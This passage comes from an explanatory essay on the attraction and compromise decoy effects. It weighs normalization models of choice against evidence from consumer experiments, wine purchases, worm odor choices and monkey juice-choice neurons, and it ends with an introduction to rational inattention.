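A smaller s makes the curve steeper. With s at 1 and no bias, the decoy at (5, 2) gives the target a value of 1.231 and the competitor 1.150. The extreme option at (8, 2) leaves all three options tied at 1, so the compromise effect must come from the bias. With the bias c at −1, the target gets 1.462 and the other two get 1.222 each. The model therefore predicts that in people with a stronger compromise effect, inferior decoys will help the target more than superior decoys hurt it. The data showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.57.

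This model fitted better than both range scaling and plain division by the menu's average. Dividing by the average favors the competitor in the running example, just as dividing by the total does. The model fitted no better than a version of divisive normalization that first raises the scores to a power, and that version fitted about as well as pairwise normalization. So even a complete map of decoy positions could not distinguish between the three formulas. None of them describes how a decision develops over time, and the ranking task did not produce usable response times.

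### Two tests of what the decoy changes

Daviet and Webb (2023), in *A test of attribute normalization via a double decoy effect*, added a second decoy whose scores fell within the range of the existing options. If people weight attributes by their range, this decoy should have no effect. Instead, the target's share relative to the competitor fell, especially among people who had responded to the first decoy. Divisive normalization fitted the choices better than range normalization.

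The result is clear evidence against pure range scaling but weaker evidence for the pairwise model. Suppose the menu already contains the decoy at (5, 2) and a second decoy arrives at (4, 5), which is inferior to the competitor. Neither range changes, and the pairwise model predicts only a tiny loss for the target, whose lead over the competitor falls from 0.0177 to 0.0167. Individual behavior also varied considerably more than Daviet and Webb had expected.

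Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, offers evidence against both models. In the experiment, 207 participants chose among gambles that they could examine and play with real dice. Castillo compared how often people chose a gamble when the decoy was designed to favor it and when the decoy was designed to favor its rival. Standard decoys changed this rate by 6.8 percentage points. Decoys that doubled the range of an attribute changed it by 4.6 points, although range scaling predicts a larger effect.

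Another set of decoys also doubled the range but was inferior to both gambles. In the running example, this is like moving the decoy from (5, 2) to (4, 2), which is no better than the competitor on the first attribute and worse on the second. Range scaling still gives the target a lead of 0.5, and pairwise normalization gives it 0.017 instead of 0.018, so neither model predicts much change. In Castillo's data, the effect became slightly negative, at −3.8 points. The statistical evidence for a reversal is weak in this comparison. It is stronger when the same people's choices are compared over time, but people also drifted toward safer gambles during the session, which could explain part of the apparent reversal. Even so, a decoy seems to produce attraction only when it is inferior to one option and not the other, and neither formula includes this requirement.

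### Explanations without efficient coding

Several older theories derive the same effects from how people gather and compare information. In decision field theory, which Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend applied to these effects in 2001, attention moves back and forth between attributes while each option accumulates a running total. Options suppress one another, and similar options do so more strongly. The decoy's total soon becomes negative, which turns its suppression of the other options into a boost, mostly for the target. Usher and McClelland's related model, the leaky competing accumulator, relies on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh disadvantages more than advantages. The target has no disadvantage compared with the decoy, but the competitor is worse than the decoy on the first attribute.

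Soltani and colleagues object that models that compare options in pairs need too many comparisons, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options. Range scaling needs only the highest and lowest score on each attribute. The objection also applies to pairwise normalization. But people do seem to make these pairwise comparisons on small menus. Landry and Webb cite an eye-tracking study by Noguchi and Stewart in which people repeatedly compared two options on a single attribute.

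An even simpler process is to count each option's wins over the others on each attribute. With the decoy at (5, 2), the target beats the decoy on both attributes and the competitor on one, for three wins. The competitor has two wins and the decoy has one. This process needs no scaling because only the order of the scores matters. With the extreme option at (8, 2), each option has two wins, so there is no compromise effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows more generally that choosing by adding up an option's ranks on each attribute can produce the attraction effect but never the compromise effect. The model in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* produces the compromise effect by assuming that people compare similar options more often, which favors the middle option.

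Counting wins also predicts that making a decoy worse will not strengthen its effect if the order of the scores stays the same. This agrees with Castillo's results for doubled ranges and with those of Huber and colleagues, but not with the stronger effect of distant decoys in the gambling experiment. If the decoy is worse than both options on both attributes, as at (3, 2), the target and competitor each gain two wins and the effect disappears.

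*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) derives the attraction effect from attention alone. If the target is obviously better than the decoy, noticing either one prompts the chooser to consider both, so the target gets considered more often. None of these explanations depends on a bounded firing range. A machine that stored every score exactly and chose by counting wins would still show an attraction effect, so the effect is not evidence that the chooser has limited capacity.

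### From an efficient code to a biased choice

Limited capacity doesn't guarantee the effect either. Webb and colleagues argue that divisive normalization minimizes choice errors under the brain's constraints, but their argument is about the values of whole options. It doesn't automatically apply to attributes that the brain scales separately and then adds. Landry and Webb prove that, with two options and two attributes, their basic model always picks the option whose scores have the larger product. It therefore prefers (3, 3) to (8, 1), even though (8, 1) has the larger sum, 9 compared with 6. If an option is worth the sum of its scores, this is a large error, and it occurs without any noise or decoy. Multiplying would be correct for the expected value of a gamble, but then the code is efficient only for choices with that structure.

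The code also has to adapt to the current menu within seconds, in one of the forms that favor the target. Efficient coding might eventually justify such a form for some environments, but the need to fit scores into a limited firing range does not justify it alone, because dividing by the menu's total also keeps responses bounded and favors the competitor.

Even with range scaling, the attraction effect depends on whether the readout corrects for the scale. This correction made no difference to choice when there was a single shared divisor, but it can change the choice when each attribute has its own scale. After the decoy is added, the first attribute has a range of 2 and the second a range of 4. If the readout multiplies each response by its range before adding, the target gets 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and the competitor gets 0 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 4, so they tie again. The correction magnifies any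 noise in the second attribute, but equally for both options, so neither gains an advantage. The neurons could therefore use their whole firing range on every menu without producing an attraction effect, if the readout weights each attribute by its current range.

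## Where the attraction effect appears, vanishes and reverses

If the attraction effect followed from how neurons must encode value, it should appear whether someone is reading prices in a table, looking at a photograph or standing in a supermarket aisle, because a neuron's firing range is bounded in all three settings.

The attraction effect appears reliably when options are shown in tables. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people online, under a plan that a journal had accepted before they collected data. Most participants chose among three versions of a product, such as paper towels, apartments or cars. The researchers varied the format (numbers or bar graphs), the layout and the order of the options, in 24 combinations. They measured the target's share of choices, counting only choices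 of the target or the competitor. Each option was the target equally often, so this share would average 50% if decoys had no effect. It was about 60% overall, and significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 combinations. This is strong evidence against IIA, but the measure cannot show a failure of regularity because it leaves out choices of the decoy.

The size of the effect depended on the display. The target's share was 62% with numbers and 58% with bars. The target's share was 66% when the options were ordered decoy, target, competitor, but only 56% when they were ordered target, competitor, decoy. The normalization formulas use only the attribute scores, so they predict the same effect in every order. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people compare neighboring options more readily, so they notice that the target beats the decoy when the two are side by side.

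The choice of products also mattered. The researchers took highlighters and paper towels from an earlier study in which the target's share was 80% or more. With the same attribute values, the target's share was now 66% even in the numerical format. Among the new products (apartments, laptops and cars), only 11 of the 24 combinations showed a significant effect. Published effects are probably too large on average, because researchers tend to reuse products that worked before.

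### Pictures and real products

In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin replaced the numbers with things people could see or taste. In one experiment, people chose between pictures of an apple and an orange, with a moldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, count an attraction effect in four of the five cases with numbers, but in only two with pictures, verbal descriptions or direct experience. Also in 2014, Yang and Lynn tested 91 scenarios and found a significant effect in 24% of those with numbers and 4% of the others. The 4% is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

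Huber and colleagues replied that the effect has preconditions. For instance, people must not already strongly prefer one of the main options, and they must notice that the decoy is worse than the target. Someone who loves oranges will pick the orange whatever the state of the second apple. This is a reasonable objection to some of the failures, but Rath and colleagues describe a later study of film choices by Trendl and others that met all of these conditions and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

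Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, found that pictures do produce the effect when they show quantities. In one experiment, about 1,500 people chose between a big, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. When the researchers added a second big bottle that was only partly full, the share choosing the full big bottle rose from 42.5% to 69.9%. Adding a partly full small bottle instead raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. These effects are larger than most found with numbers.

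When the options differed in qualities such as color or typeface, the effect reversed. People who wanted an arrow sign for a front gate chose between two color schemes, and 40.3% picked the target. Adding a sign with a similar color scheme but a distorted arrow lowered the target's share to 31.5%. Only two people chose the distorted sign. The competitor's share rose from 59.7% to 68.5%, which violates regularity as the attraction effect does, but favors the competitor instead of the target. Brendl and colleagues speculate that people treat the two similar signs as one category, so the flaw in one counts against both.

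The difference between quantities and qualities fits normalization theories fairly well, because neurons can rescale a quantity such as volume but not a quality such as typeface. The reversal is harder to explain with these theories. Numbers don't always produce attraction either. Hasan and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and Trueblood that found a weak reversal when people used numbers to choose between tasks of different length and difficulty.

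### Was the decoy clearly worse?

Similar reversals occur in tasks with a correct answer. Spektor and colleagues asked people to pick the largest of three rectangles, and found that a decoy made people less likely to choose the target when the rectangles were arranged in a triangle on the screen. Rath and colleagues reply that such decoys are not properly asymmetric. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is wider than the competitor, but the task is to compare areas. The target and competitor both have an area of 50 and the decoy has an area of 40, so someone who judges areas has no reason to favor the target.

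To test this explanation, Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes and asked people which one would need the least sand to fill out into a square. They first showed the shapes in pairs. People correctly rejected the decoy more often when it was paired with the target than with the competitor. The difference was 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. They then showed three shapes in a triangle. The target's share was 53.7% with stars, a significant attraction effect, and 50.0% with rectangles. Rath and colleagues also reanalyzed a second data set from Spektor's group and found no reliable effect in either direction.

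These results cast doubt on the reversal with rectangles, but clear dominance does not explain all the findings. The rectangles showed some asymmetry in pairs and still produced no effect when arranged in a triangle. In the arrow-sign experiment, people clearly saw the decoy as inferior to the target. They may also have thought it worse than the competitor, but in that case it should have had no effect, and it actually made them less likely to choose the target.

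If people have to notice that one option beats another before the decoy can work, the effect probably depends on which comparisons they make, and a bounded firing range doesn't determine that.

### Wine, subscriptions and restaurants

Shoppers face many more options than people in experiments do. Devine, Goulding and colleagues, in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain in 2019. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other had better ratings on Vivino, a wine-rating app. When either wine in a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines in the store, its share relative to its rival rose by roughly 1 percentage point.

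With so much data, an effect of this size is easy to distinguish from zero, but its cause is less certain. The average can be worse than the target even if no actual wine is. For example, a £6 wine rated 3.8 does not dominate a £4 wine rated 3.3 or a £12 wine rated 3.9, but it does dominate their average, which costs £8 and is rated 3.6. Devine and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that a wine also did better when it dominated a larger proportion of the individual alternatives. However, sales records don't show what was on the shelves, so they assumed that the options were the wines people bought in the same store on the same day, which means that every decoy was a wine somebody wanted. Stores also choose their stock to suit local customers, whose tastes could affect both the selection and the sales.

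The effect was close to zero among people who bought wine often. Experience should not remove the effect if it comes from the way neurons encode price and quality, but it could if people use the other wines to judge what counts as a good price, because experienced buyers have less to learn from them. Frequent buyers may also pick up their usual bottle without comparing anything, in which case we can learn little from the data about how they would choose if they did compare. Devine and colleagues also cite a large field experiment on a flight-booking site that found no attraction effect.

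Kato and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed 7,584 artists who offered two plans, encouraging them to add a third that cost more than the better plan but gave the same reward. Another 994 artists received no email. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists added such a plan, compared with 0.9% of the others. The estimated effect on sales was not quite significant overall (p = 0.054) and was significant only for artists in the middle half of the sales distribution.

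Kato and colleagues read the estimate for that middle group as a 5.7% increase in sales. But they measured sales on a logarithmic scale, so their coefficient of 5.75 means that sales multiplied by about 300. The estimate is so large because the method attributes the whole difference between the two groups to the extra 3.5% of artists who added a decoy. The overall estimate implies that artists who received the email sold about 20% more on average, which is far too much for so few decoys to explain. Chance or some other effect of the email seems more likely. The extra sales also came from an increase in the number of subscribers, whereas an attraction effect should move subscribers from the cheap plan to the better one. And a fan who wants to support an artist may not see a higher price for the same reward as worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that decoys work in real markets.

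Restaurant choices provide evidence about normalization more generally. In *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, Otto, Devine and colleagues (2022) studied 53,118 reviews by 4,591 frequent Yelp reviewers, treating each review as a choice among restaurants of the same type in the same neighborhood. People were less likely to choose the highest-rated restaurant when the average rating of the options was higher. In a conference abstract on this work, Otto and colleagues report that a divisive normalization model describes the pattern well.

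Models without normalization predict this pattern too. In Luce's formula, an option with a score of 5 gets 71% of choices against two rivals that each score 1, and 45% if the rivals each score 3. Better rivals take more customers, which is consistent with IIA. Maarten Speekenbrink, a commenter on the abstract, suggested another explanation, which is that ratings are noisy, so the highest-rated restaurant is less likely to be the best when several have similar ratings. A follow-up experiment is more informative, because people's expectations of a restaurant depended on the ratings of the others even when people did not have to choose. That is evidence of relative judgment, but not of an attraction effect.

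### A worm with 302 neurons

If limited capacity made context-dependent choice unavoidable, a very small nervous system should show it readily. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and needs only two pairs, called AWC and AWA, to approach attractive odors in the air. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (2019), Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, including Louie, placed 200 to 400 worms at the center of a dish with drops of two or three odors around them. An anesthetic kept the worms where they arrived. After about an hour, the researchers counted how many had gone to odor A and to odor B, with and without odor C.

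In most tests, adding odor C did not detectably change how often worms chose odor A relative to odor B. This was true when the two AWC neurons sensed all three odors, and also when the test involved the AWA neurons. The ratio changed when C activated a neuron that sensed A but not B. For example, both AWC neurons sense benzaldehyde (A), the AWA neurons sense pyrazine (B), and only one AWC neuron senses butanone (C). Adding butanone made the worms less likely to choose benzaldehyde over pyrazine. In some other tests with this kind of overlap, the preference reversed.

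Cohen and colleagues explain this with divisive normalization inside each neuron, so one odor weakens the response to another only if the same neuron senses both. Suppose the worm's attraction to A is 60, split evenly between two neurons, and its attraction to B is 50 and comes from other neurons. If C halves the response of one of A's neurons, the attraction to A falls to 45, below the attraction to B. If four neurons share the response to A equally, halving one of them lowers the attraction to A only to 52.5, which is still above B's. If C halves the responses to both odors, their ratio stays the same, as it would with a single shared divisor.

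The experiments fit this explanation. Normal worms showed no consistent violation of IIA when all four neurons sensed A. The experiments also included mutants in which a second copy of the butanone-sensing neuron replaced the other AWC neuron. These worms reversed their preferences at lower concentrations of C and violated IIA in tests where normal worms did not. Since they had the same number of neurons as normal worms, the difference in behavior came from the wiring.

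This is evidence against the strongest form of the capacity argument. The worm's neurons have a bounded range and noise in every test, yet IIA usually held. The model includes normalization in the balanced cases too, so normalization alone did not break IIA either. The results still allow a weaker version, in which scarce neurons make violations more likely but not inevitable. An animal with few neurons and many odors to detect has to use some neurons for several odors, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that evolution may have traded some consistency for a wider range of odors.

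"Usually held" needs some qualification, because most of the tests had only six to eight repetitions and could have missed a small change, and because the proportion of violations depends on which odors researchers choose. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, searched for violations and found a large one. Worms preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl by about two to one, but the preference reversed to about two to one for diacetyl when the researchers added a third odor that attracted only about 10% of the worms. Diacetyl's share rose from about a third to more than half, which violates regularity as well as IIA. Even so, in more than 85% of paired tests the worms preferred the odor that was more attractive on its own. Only 3% of the sets of three stimuli that the researchers could classify with confidence produced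 a cycle, in which worms prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, likewise describe worms that choose as if maximizing economic utility.

An odor test cannot show how an animal weighs price against quality, because the odors have no separate attributes to trade off. For the same reason, none of them can be a decoy like the third car or the third beer. Odor C may also make A harder to smell without changing how much the worm values it. The researchers infer a worm's choice from where it ends up after moving through changing concentrations, not from watching it inspect three options and pick one. They also measure shares of a population, so the ratio could change without any worm changing its preference. This would happen if some worms always favored A, others always favored B, and odor C mostly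 attracted the first kind. Worms in these experiments are nearly identical genetically, which makes this less likely, but their experiences on the dish still differ.

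## Monkey neurons that adapt while choices stay the same

The third step in the argument for inevitability is that the readout does not correct for adaptation. Experiments on shoppers measure only choices, so they reveal little about whether this is true. Experiments on monkeys choosing between juices are a better test, because researchers know which neurons encode the value of each juice and how those neurons adapt.

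*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which a monkey chooses between two juices. Colored squares appear on both sides of a screen, with the color showing the kind of juice and the number of squares showing the number of drops. The monkey chooses by moving its eyes to one side. It prefers juice A drop for drop, but will choose juice B if offered enough drops of it. The relative value of the juices is the number of drops of B that the monkey treats as equal to one drop of A. In one session it was 4.1.

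The recordings come from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Each offer value cell in this area responds to the amount of one particular juice on offer, and its firing rate changes almost linearly with that amount. Other cells signal which juice the monkey picked or how much the picked juice was worth, but Rustichini and colleagues treat the offer value cells as the main input to the decision.

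The slope of the line depends on the range of amounts in the session. If juice A never exceeds 2 drops, a fully adapted cell reaches its top firing rate at 2 drops. If the amounts go up to 10, it reaches that rate at 10, and each drop adds a fifth as many spikes. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) showed in lecture slides that this scaling held across 937 offer value responses, from sessions with value ranges between 2 and 10. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports similar evidence from brain scans of people choosing between immediate and delayed payments.

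This range adaptation differs from divisive normalization in what counts as context. An offer value cell adapts to the amounts of its own juice over many trials. According to a research summary by Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis, the cell's response does not depend on which other juice is on offer, a property the laboratory calls menu invariance. *Neuronal representations of value* contrasts these cells with neurons in the parietal cortex, where Louie and colleagues found divisive normalization.

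### Doubling one juice's range

Each group of cells adapts to its own juice, so if a later stage simply compared firing rates, the monkey's choices would depend on the range of each juice. In an example from Rustichini and colleagues, juice A ranges from 0 to 2 drops and juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A makes the A cells fire at half their maximum rate, and 2.5 drops of B do the same for the B cells, so the monkey would be indifferent between them. If B's range doubles to 10 while A's stays the same, the B cells need 5 drops to reach half their maximum, so the monkey would demand 5 drops of B for one of A. An experimenter could set any exchange rate by choosing the ranges. Padoa-Schioppa and Rustichini (2014), in *Rational Attention and Adaptive Coding*, had already pointed out that adaptive coding implies a dependence on the environment that behavior does not show.

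Rustichini and colleagues tested the prediction in 220 sessions with two monkeys. Each session had two blocks of 110 to 260 trials, and the researchers halved or doubled the range of one juice between blocks. They alternated between increases and decreases because the relative value of two juices tends to rise over the day as monkeys become less thirsty. They also kept the proportions of the two juices chosen and drunk the same in both blocks so that boredom with one juice or a habit of picking it would not distort the comparison.

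If the monkeys compared raw firing rates, the relative value should have differed between blocks by a factor of two. The mean ratio between blocks was 1.006, which is indistinguishable from 1 (p = 0.81) and clearly below 2 (p < 10⁻³⁷). With 220 sessions, the standard version of the test can't give a p-value much smaller than the second one, so the ratio must have been below 2 in practically every session.

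These sessions measured only choices. The recordings in the same paper come from a separate experiment, so we have to assume the neurons adapted in these sessions too. They may not have adapted completely, since Conen and Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2019 that neurons in this area adapt only partially to the value range. Suppose the B cells had adapted halfway, so that each drop of B produced 15% of their maximum rate rather than 10%. Comparing raw firing rates would then make one drop of A worth 3.3 drops of B instead of 5, a ratio of 1.33 between blocks. Even with this partial adaptation, the ratio is still much too large. If practically all the ratios were between 0 and 2 and they averaged about 1, the standard error of the mean could not have been much above 0.07.

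### Rescaling the connections

Rustichini and colleagues propose that the connections from the offer value cells to the next stage change strength to compensate. In their model, the monkey chooses A when

K_A R_A > K_B R_B

where R_A is the pooled response of the A cells and K_A is the strength of their connections. Preferences stay the same if K_A / K_B equals the ratio of the two value ranges, ρQ_A / Q_B. Here ρ is the relative value and Q is the largest amount of each juice on offer. In the example, ρ is 2.5, so A's range of 2 drops is worth 5 drops of B. When B's range is also 5, the connections should be equally strong. When B's range is 10, the connections from the B cells should be twice as strong as those from the A cells.

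| | B up to 5 drops | B up to 10, connections unchanged | B up to 10, connections rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response to one drop of A (share of maximum) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Response to one drop of B (share of maximum) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strength of B's connections relative to A's | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drops of B that match one drop of A | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

*Rational Attention and Adaptive Coding* suggests that this adjustment could come from Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons changes according to how active both are at the same time.

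### What adaptation is for

If the next stage undoes the adaptation, it is not obvious why the neurons should adapt at all. Rustichini and colleagues' answer is that a correction can remove a bias but cannot remove noise. In their model, a neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial with a variance equal to its mean. Pooling many neurons averages out most of this noise but not all of it, because neurons for the same juice share a little of it (a correlation of 0.01). The probability of choosing A is

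P(A) = Φ( (K_A q_A t_A − K_B q_B t_B) / √(χ(K_A² q_A t_A + K_B² q_B t_B)) )

where q is the number of drops on offer, t is the slope of the response, and χ is a quarter of the noise correlation.

Doubling both connection strengths doubles the top and bottom of this fraction, leaving it unchanged. Doubling both slopes doubles the top but multiplies the bottom by only √2, so choices become more accurate. The best slope is therefore the steepest that the maximum firing rate allows, which is complete range adaptation. Rustichini and colleagues prove that this slope maximizes the expected payoff, meaning the average value of the juice the monkey chooses. For example, if a monkey with fully adapted cells picks the better of two offers 95% of the time, the same monkey with a fixed slope suited to ranges ten times as wide would pick it only about 70% of the time, however well the next stage corrected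 for the scale.

When the two value ranges are unequal, the correction that maximizes payoff in the model still leaves a small bias toward the juice with the larger range. The best policy under these limits is therefore slightly context-dependent, although the 220 sessions showed no detectable bias.

The model also predicts that wider ranges make choices less reliable even after the correction, because the same number of spikes has to cover more value. In 164 sessions of the recording experiment, the curve relating choices to offers was shallower when the ranges were wider, with correlations of −0.41 in one monkey and −0.26 in the other. The relationship also held within individual pairs of juices, so it was not just a difference between pairs. Neural noise may not be the whole cause, because a monkey might take less care over a one-drop difference when offers go up to ten drops. Still, a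 corrected code should produce this pattern, in which the range affects how often the monkey makes mistakes but not the exchange rate between the juices.

To estimate the benefit of adaptation, Rustichini and colleagues compared the value the monkeys lost through mistakes with the value they would have lost by choosing at random. The monkeys picked the less valuable offer in 8.7% of trials and lost about 5% as much value as they would have by choosing at random. In simulations, making the choice curve half as steep raised this figure to 15%, and making it a tenth as steep raised it to 55%. By the formula above, these correspond to neurons tuned to ranges four times and a hundred times too wide. A hundredfold mismatch is plausible because, as the laboratory notes in its summary, one person's choices can involve a few dollars on one occasion and thousands on another.

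### Straight lines where steps would earn more

The neurons adapt the slope of their response but not its shape, which was not the best one for this task. Suppose A always comes as a single drop worth two drops of B, while B varies from 0 to 5 drops. All the monkey needs to know about B is whether there are more than two drops. The best B cell would be silent below two drops, fire at half its maximum at two, and at its maximum above that. In 200 of the 208 sessions, at least one juice came as a single drop whenever both were on offer, so step-shaped responses would have earned the monkey the most juice. But the 447 offer value responses were close to straight lines.

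They also did not match the distribution of offers, whereas a code that conveys the most information would. In one session, 169 of 247 trials offered one drop of A, and only 39 offered two or three. A code fitted to these frequencies would have used about two thirds of its range to distinguish no juice from one drop.

Padoa-Schioppa (2023), in *Optimal coding of offer values in orbitofrontal cortex*, states that nearly straight lines maximize payoff only when the two value ranges are equal and all combinations of offers are equally likely. The monkeys' small losses suggest that the wrong shape reduced their payoff by at most 5%. Rustichini and colleagues speculate that evolution favored straight lines because they help keep choices transitive, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Straight lines also make the correction easy, because the next stage can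 undo a change of slope with a single multiplication. With a step-shaped response, three drops and five drops of B produce the same firing rate, so multiplication cannot recover the difference between them.

### Evidence for the correction

The stable choices show that something prevents the bias, but they do not show that connections change strength. A clue comes from *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, in which Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed a weak electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys considered two offers. Cells for the two juices are mixed together there, so the current made both groups fire more. If the next stage compared raw firing rates, the extra spikes should roughly have canceled out. Instead, choices shifted toward the juice with the larger value range, as expected if each spike from that juice's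 cells has a larger effect on the choice.

A referee of the submitted version, *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, suggested another explanation for the bias: a monkey confused by the current might fall back on the juice it usually chose, which might also have been the one with the larger range. But the bias persisted in sessions where the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often.

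Padoa-Schioppa's 2023 abstract describes a more direct test, which estimates connection strengths from the activity of 20 to 120 neurons recorded together. The preliminary results agreed with the predicted ratio, but they came from a small data set, and the method infers connections statistically rather than measuring them directly.

Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, suggest that no correction may be needed. They propose that these neurons compute value from attributes, such as a juice's taste and amount, and adapt to the range of each attribute. A wider range of amounts would then change how the neurons respond to the quantity of either juice, leaving the exchange rate between the juices roughly the same. The neurons would seem to adapt only partially to the range of any one juice, which fits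 Conen and Padoa-Schioppa's finding. However, Rustichini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that each group of cells adapts to the range of its own juice, regardless of the other's. Under either account, neurons can adapt to the context without changing the animal's preference between two juices.

### Gamblers whose preferences moved

Preferences sometimes change with the range of gains on offer. Brochard and colleagues reanalyzed data from two groups of 54 people, who each accepted or rejected 256 gambles with an even chance of a gain or a loss. Both groups faced losses of $5 to $20, but the gains ranged from $5 to $20 in one group and from $10 to $40 in the other. Among gambles with expected values that both groups encountered, the group with the narrow range of gains accepted 54% and the group with the wide range accepted 41%.

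Losses counted about 45% more relative to gains in the wide-range group than in the narrow-range group. If neurons adapted completely and nothing corrected for it, losses would have counted twice as much, because doubling the range of gains would halve the weight of each dollar gained. The groups started with almost identical attitudes to losses, and the difference became significant after 32 gambles, although a test of whether it grew over time was not significant. Neural adaptation is one explanation, but people may also hold out for better gambles when generous ones are common.

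After every trial, the monkeys drank the juice they had chosen, whereas the gamblers did not find out what they had won or lost until the end. If the next stage has to learn its correction from experience, this difference could explain why the monkeys' preferences stayed the same and the gamblers' did not. But feedback cannot be the full explanation, because people in some learning tasks get feedback and still show no such correction. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* also found that monkeys' utility curves, which describe how much they value different amounts of a reward, changed with the distribution of rewards.

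### Could the brain correct for a decoy?

The monkeys in the juice experiment had at least 110 trials to adjust to each set of ranges. A decoy may be on the menu for only a few seconds, which is too short for connections that take dozens of trials to change. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that a correction that lags behind the neurons' adaptation might explain framing and anchoring effects, in which the wording of a choice or an irrelevant number influences a decision. Their experiment could have missed a brief lag because it measured the relative value over a whole block. If a monkey demanded too much B for the first ten trials after a change, the measured value would have changed little.

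But slow adaptation also makes decoys less of a problem. Offer value cells adapt over many trials, so a single decoy barely changes their responses, and the next stage has almost nothing to correct. Changes within a trial are the harder case, and they occur in the parietal neurons that Louie and colleagues recorded. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports them as well.

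To correct for these fast changes, the next stage would need to receive the current scale on every trial and multiply by it. Neural limits do not obviously rule this out, because a circuit that divides by the total value on the menu already has some signal of that total and could pass it on.

Activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps direct the eyes, may change quickly in how it depends on the menu. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports that activity just after a monkey looks at an item depends on the other items on the menu. Late in the same look, activity for an item of a given value no longer depends on them, once the analysis accounts for the monkey's choice. But this late activity comes shortly before the reward, so it may reflect a decision the monkey has already made.

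The laboratory acknowledges in its summary that current ideas about these circuits rest almost entirely on choices between two options, and it lists choices among three or more for further research. Until someone records offer value cells while adding and removing a third juice, the evidence against the third step covers only scales that last long enough for the brain to learn them.

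## What a limit on information implies in theory

The monkey experiments tested the third step in the argument for inevitability. The second step is the mathematical claim that the efficient code for bounded, noisy neurons adapts to the options at hand. We can check it by working out the best code for a given limit.

### A code fitted to a lifetime of values

Suppose a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second, and a fraction v / (v + 50) of the values an animal meets in its life are below v. Half of them are then below 50, and a tenth are above 450. The response curve that uses every firing rate equally often is 100 times this fraction:

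r(v) = 100 v / (v + 50)

This fixed curve gives option A, worth 60, a response of 54.5 and option B, worth 50, a response of 50, whatever other options are available. With late noise of 5, the animal picks A over B about 74% of the time, but it picks an option worth 460 over one worth 450 only 51% of the time.

An animal with this code has noise and a bounded firing range, but its choices follow a random utility model, so they can't violate regularity. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choices satisfy IIA exactly. This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim that context-dependent choice is unavoidable. Separate fixed curves for price and quality would not produce an attraction effect either.

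Efficient coding makes choice depend on context only when the expected distribution of inputs changes. In *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, the economist Michael Woodford describes an experiment by Frydman and Jin in which people quickly judged whether a two-digit number was above or below 65. People were slower and made more mistakes on numbers close to 65 when the numbers came from a wider range. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* reports that monkeys' choices also adapt to recent rewards in a way that fits efficient coding.

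Such a change in the code can leave average preferences unchanged. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* describes a model by Khaw and colleagues in which people represent amounts of money with noise and compensate by moving their estimates toward the amounts they expect. This shrinks a large prize more than a small price, so people seem averse to risk. With the parameters that fit an experiment from 1951, someone who pays 5 cents for an even chance of a prize needs the prize to be about 10.5 cents to find the gamble worthwhile. If the spread of amounts doubles and the code stretches to cover it, the noise doubles too. This break-even prize stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of noise to spread, but the probability of accepting a gamble with a 12-cent prize falls from 91% to 75%. The monkeys' choices between juices showed the same pattern.

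### Paying for information

Rational inattention is a theory of what people would choose to learn about their options if learning took time or effort. It makes no assumptions about neurons or response curves. Christopher Sims introduced it to economics, and *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives its implications for choices from a menu.

The theory measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible state of the world. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces entropy. If a chooser starts with no idea which of two options is better and a look at them leaves it 90% sure, the look has provided 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. To learn as much by asking yes-or-no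 questions, the chooser would need roughly 0.53 questions per decision, on average over many decisions.

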